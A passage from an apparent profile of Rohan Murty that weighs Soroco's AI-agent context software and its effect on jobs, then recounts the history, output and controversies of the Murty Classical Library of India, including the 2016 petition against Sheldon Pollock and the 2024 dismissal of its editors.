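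The comparison with websites can also count against Murty. If several suppliers sell context software to everyone, having it will soon be normal. Murty could answer that the software's contents are private to each company, which is partly true, but Cognizant also plans industry-wide templates and reusable context packs. The more of this material several clients can use, the less it sets any one of them apart.

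A second difficulty is deciding which habits an agent should learn. Soroco sells Scout on the promise that existing office work is full of waste, whereas Kumar and Murty warn that redesigning everything from scratch could destroy what makes a company good. At the insurer with a hundred ways of settling claims, the work graph shows which way is most common or fastest. Judging whether the decisions were correct takes other evidence, such as appeals or later audits. Kumar and Murty suggest learning from high-performing teams, but someone must first identify those teams.

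Agents may also eventually be able to gather much of this knowledge themselves by reading a company's documents and asking its staff questions, which would make a separate recording system less valuable. Murty's best reply is that people do not write down many of their workarounds and may not notice them, so only a record of actual work would reveal them.

### Teammates or replacements

Murty says AI should work as a member of a team. He told Hahn that the important question is whether AI can "accelerate entire teams", and Kumar said in the same profile that the technology is "not about replacing jobs". In their joint article, they expect agents to handle routine cases and pass exceptions to people, who would have more time for persuasion, collaboration and unclear problems.

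This differs in emphasis from the early job listing, in which Soroco proposed to "replace and/or augment human effort". The company's uses for its data have changed less, and Scout's privacy policy still lists "automation" and "elimination" among the options, along with training and standardisation. In the pharmaceutical example, Soroco reported faster processing and far fewer complaints, but did not say what happened to the employees who had done the manual steps.

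An agent can work well with employees and still reduce the number of people a company needs. Suppose ten employees handle insurance claims and an agent takes over 30% of their work. Seven people can do the rest. To keep all ten fully occupied, the company would need about 43% more claims or other useful work for them. Some companies will find that work, especially if lower costs attract customers, but the employer, not the software maker, decides whether to keep the staff.

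The pressure is greatest in IT services, where Cognizant and Infosys have long earned money from the work of large staffs. Murty's 2015 warning applies here. If companies that automate slowly lose business to those that automate faster, an employer who wants to keep the whole team may not be able to afford to.

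## The Murty Classical Library of India

As a doctoral student in 2010, Murty gave Harvard $5.2 million to found the Murty Classical Library of India. Harvard University Press published the first five volumes in January 2015 and hopes to reach 500 within a century.

### From computer science to Indian philosophy

Murty told Hahn that he was in his office seven days a week during his first year at Harvard. He later made friends in history, philosophy and other departments, and through them he met Parimal Patil, a professor of Sanskrit and Indian philosophy. Murty took several of Patil's courses, usually as the only computer science student, and then many others in history, art history and philosophy. He says Patil's courses showed him "different ways of making arguments".

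Murty does not read Sanskrit, but one of his classes was on the *Shlokavartika*, a work by the seventh-century philosopher Kumarila Bhatta. In it, Kumarila argues that people may trust what they see or hear until something contradicts it, because if every belief had to be proved by another, the process would never end.

His own schooling included little of this. He told Hahn that his class in India spent two years on *The Merchant of Venice* and two on *Hamlet*, and read Tennyson and Whitman with "no cultural understanding" of what the poems meant. In the United States he met students from other countries who seemed to know their own classics well. He hopes the library will place Indian works beside Greek and Latin ones, and that students in India will read them.

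### The Loeb and Clay libraries

The idea for the series came from Sheldon Pollock, a Sanskrit scholar at Columbia University. In the spring of 2009 he sketched it on a napkin in a café with Sharmila Sen, an editor at Harvard University Press, according to the Harvard Gazette's *A literary colossus* (2015). They needed an endowment because, Sen said, "the marketplace doesn't support these kinds of books". They met Murty that autumn and persuaded him in one meeting. Sen told the Mittal Institute (2022), Harvard's South Asia centre, that "the Murtys" decided within weeks to fund the series, so his family seems to have shared in the decision.

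Their model was the Loeb Classical Library, which prints Greek and Latin works with an English translation on the facing page. James Loeb had wanted to be a professor of classics but was shut out of academic life because he was Jewish. He paid for the library so that people outside universities could read these works. It began in 1911 and now has more than 550 volumes.

A similar series for Sanskrit already existed. John Clay, an investment banker who had studied Sanskrit at Oxford, founded the Clay Sanskrit Library in 1999 to make the classics "available to the general public", according to the library's *CSL People*. Pollock was one of its editors. The series stopped at 56 volumes, and its funding ended in 2008. The Murty library took over its purpose but covers 14 languages, including Tamil, Persian and Urdu, rather than only Sanskrit. It generally prints each language in its own script,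 whereas Clay's books printed Sanskrit in Latin letters.

Open Magazine's *The Murty Classical Library of India is a love marriage* reported that the new series' endowment was meant to pay for five volumes a year for 100 years. Divided among 500 books, $5.2 million is only $10,400 each, so the plan depends on investing the money and spending the returns. A university endowment typically pays out 4 to 5% a year, which here would be $208,000 to $260,000, or about $42,000 to $52,000 for each of the five books. Sales provide additional income.

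### How the series works

An editorial board of scholars chooses the texts and the translators. Each editor is responsible for one area, such as Sanskrit, Persian or the languages of southern India. A separate oversight board, which Patil chairs, handles governance and business. According to five former editors, Harvard's provost makes the final decision on appointments to both boards under the gift agreement (Cox, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Statement regarding the Murty Classical Library of India*).

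Many of the works have never appeared in English, and some have no reliable modern edition in the original language, so the translator may first have to compare manuscripts and establish the text. Each book prints the original on the left-hand page and the English on the right, and includes an introduction and notes.

To print so many scripts well, Harvard University Press commissioned new typefaces for Bangla, Hindi, Kannada, Panjabi, Sanskrit and Telugu, which are free for non-commercial use. The designers often worked from older models. According to the Murty Classical Library of India, the letters of the Panjabi typeface resemble those in a manuscript prayer book owned by the Sikh queen Rani Jindan. Since 2021 the Press has also sold short, English-only paperbacks.

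Charles Hallisey translated the third volume, *Therigatha: Poems of the First Buddhist Women*, from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. Its poets were senior nuns who wrote about sex, children, ageing and death, often as advice to younger women. One compares her thighs in youth to "the trunk of an elephant" and in old age to "bamboo sticks". Another asks, "What does being a woman have to do with it?" and answers that only a settled heart and clear sight matter.

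Estimates of the poems' age range from about 2,300 to 2,600 years. Sen has described them as the earliest known writing by women, but the hymns attributed to the Sumerian priestess Enheduanna are much older. The Harvard Gazette more cautiously describes the book as probably the first *collection* of women's writing. The poems had been translated many times, but Pollock, who as general editor had an interest in promoting the book, told the Gazette that this was the first version "that really works".

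### Output, prices and readers

The library had published 47 volumes by its tenth anniversary in January 2025 and planned three more that year, according to Publishers Weekly's *Harvard University Press Celebrates Decade of Indian Translations with New Anthology*. Hahn gives the total as 50 in March 2026. That is about 4.5 a year since January 2015, slightly below the five a year the plan requires. At this pace, the 500th volume would appear about 112 years after the library's launch.

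However, the total of 50 probably includes the English-only paperbacks. The entry *Murty classical library of India* in CiNii, a Japanese library catalogue, lists numbered volumes only up to 40 in 2025, and a paperback drawn from an earlier book keeps that book's number. Forty bilingual volumes work out to about 3.6 a year, and at that rate 500 would take about 140 years.

Publication has also slowed, from 18 numbered volumes in the first four years to only seven from 2023 to 2025. The series contains far fewer works than volumes, because 15 of the 40 volumes belong to two long works, *The History of Akbar*, a Persian chronicle of the Mughal emperor, and *The Epic of Ram*, a Hindi retelling of the Ramayana.

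The books are cheap in India, where HarperCollins India distributes them. In 2015 the Harvard Gazette put the expected price of paperbacks there at $3 to $5. At least one cost more at the launch, at 495 rupees (then about $8), according to Open Magazine's *The Great Big Indian Library*. Prices have hardly risen since. A 400-page volume from 2025 costs 489 rupees, according to The Book Review's *A Precious Archive* (2026). Sen says the endowment makes such prices possible. Hahn writes that the series has "enjoyed success" in India, the United States and Europe, but gives no sales figures.

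Reviews have been mostly positive. In The Book Review, an Indian journal, a reviewer of two Buddhist volumes found them "rigorous enough for scholars and accessible enough for the general reader", and complained only that some books in the series are "chunky". The Financial Times called the anniversary anthology, *Ten Indian Classics*, "a dance along 2,500 years" of literature, in a review that the library reproduces on its website.

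Such praise is good evidence that the books are readable and well made, but weaker evidence that the translations are accurate. A reviewer must know the original language to judge accuracy, and if a work has never been translated before, the reviewer has no earlier version to compare. Sen describes the work as "uncharted territory" and says it is hard to balance beautiful English against fidelity to the original.

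### The petition against Sheldon Pollock

The loudest criticism of the library concerned its general editor, Sheldon Pollock. In late February 2016, 132 academics and public figures asked Murty and his father to replace Pollock and reorganise the editorial board. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, started the online petition, *Removal of Sheldon Pollock as mentor and Chief Editor*, which eventually drew 18,332 supporters.

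Dozens of the original signatories taught Sanskrit or worked at institutions of traditional learning, and they included the heads of Sanskrit at Delhi University and the University of Hyderabad. About 40 others were engineers, scientists or mathematicians. N. Gopalaswami, a former head of India's election commission, also signed.

The petitioners objected first to Pollock's scholarship. Much of it concerns the *shastras*, Sanskrit treatises that set out the principles of subjects such as law, medicine and grammar. In a 1985 paper, he argued that Sanskrit culture held that theory precedes and governs practice. The treatises drew their authority from the Vedas, scriptures regarded as eternal, and he thought this made social customs look natural and unchangeable, which served those in power. The petitioners took this as proof of "deep antipathy" towards Indian civilisation. They also cited *The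 Battle for Sanskrit* by Rajiv Malhotra, a prominent critic of Western scholarship on India.

Their second complaint was that Pollock was not politically neutral enough to run the series. He had just signed two statements condemning the government's action against students at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, where protesters had chanted slogans for Kashmir's independence and, according to the petitioners, for India's destruction.

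They wanted the work done in India, with a role for the communities that still practise the traditions in the texts. They also asked for written standards for the whole series, covering untranslatable words and disputed theories about India's early history.

Murty refused to remove Pollock. "I cannot agree with what I do not believe in," he said, according to NDTV's *Sheldon Pollock Stays, Says Rohan Murty On Protests Against Sanskrit Scholar* (2016). He told reporters that the library would hire the best scholar for each language regardless of nationality, and that none of the petitioners had raised a complaint with him in the previous six years. Scroll.in quoted him as saying it was "quite rich" to comment from "the peanut gallery". If the provost has the final word on appointments, Murty could not have dismissed Pollock on his own, but his support as a donor still mattered.

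Other scholars attacked the petition's evidence. Its first version quoted a 2012 lecture in which Pollock asked whether any decision makers would deny that "Western knowledge has won and South Asian knowledge has lost". Wujastyk (2016), in *Against the petition against Prof. Pollock*, replied that Pollock was presenting this view to answer it. The petitioners then replaced the quotation with a line from the 1985 paper, and Ramakrishnan (2016), in *Some Important Points*, admitted a "technical error". The historian Janaki Nair (2016) pointed out that the change came in the middle of the campaign, so some people had signed a text with different evidence.

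Two signatories, K. Ramasubramanian and M. D. Srinivas, defended the original charge in a reply that Ramakrishnan published. They said that Pollock never fully refuted the view he described. He allowed that some Indian knowledge, such as the analysis of compound words, might still be true for everyone, but held that most of it makes no such claim and is valuable mainly as a record of human consciousness. They also challenged the 1985 paper, arguing that theory did not always govern practice, since astronomy texts tell readers to keep testing procedures by observation and medical texts tell them to use their own judgement.

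This second point is a serious scholarly objection, and the passages the petitioners quote from the lecture do support part of their account of his views. But someone who disagrees with a text can still translate it well or choose good translators. The petitioners named no mistranslation in any of the nine volumes then in print, only one of which was translated from Sanskrit, the language at the centre of the complaint. *Rebuttal to Removal of Sheldon Pollock as Mentor & Chief Editor*, a counter-petition, emphasised that they had not disputed the translations themselves.

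Politics probably mattered more than philology in the petition. Ramasubramanian and Srinivas themselves called the university statements the "main issue". Vajpeyi (2016), in *MCLI / Pollock Petition*, added that the organisers wanted scholarly attention for Malhotra's book. That motive is possible but hard to prove.

The petitioners had a stronger case about where the work was done. All the translators of the first nine volumes had made their careers at universities outside India. Later translators included scholars living in India, such as the Urdu critic Shamsur Rahman Faruqi. A single written standard for interpretation would have been much harder to apply, because the series includes Buddhist, Hindu, Jain, Muslim and Sikh works that disagree with one another.

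### The change of editors

Pollock stayed for six more years. Cox and colleagues, the remaining scholars on the editorial board, wrote that he "was forced to resign" in 2022, two years before he had planned to retire. They also wrote that Patil decided not to appoint a successor and later almost stopped communicating with them. In January 2024 Patil dismissed all five scholars. They reported that he blamed them for a "breakdown of trust" and thought they had lost confidence in the library's mission, which they denied.

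The oversight board described the change as routine. It said in a statement that all such positions have limited terms and that Harvard's rules require boards to be renewed periodically (Murty Classical Library of India, 2024). This accounts for some turnover, but not for removing five editors at once while they were supervising 43 books under contract, about 12 years' work at the library's usual pace. The oversight board also said it had consulted the provost's office before acting. The editors had asked that same office for an external review of the dismissals, so it could hardly have been a neutral judge. Neither side mentioned any involvement by Murty.

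In March 2024 the editorial board had two members, the poet and critic Ranjit Hoskote and the translator and editor Mini Krishnan, and the oversight board promised to add others that academic year. One scholar wrote in *MLCI*, a message to a specialist mailing list, that both were well qualified for such a board but that editing the texts also takes training in historical languages. Deccan Herald's *Ambitious Murty lit project row not affecting translators* reported that translators from Kannada had learned their contracts still stood. One of the two volumes the Press published in 2025 was *The Questions of Milinda*, by Maria Heim, one of the dismissed editors.
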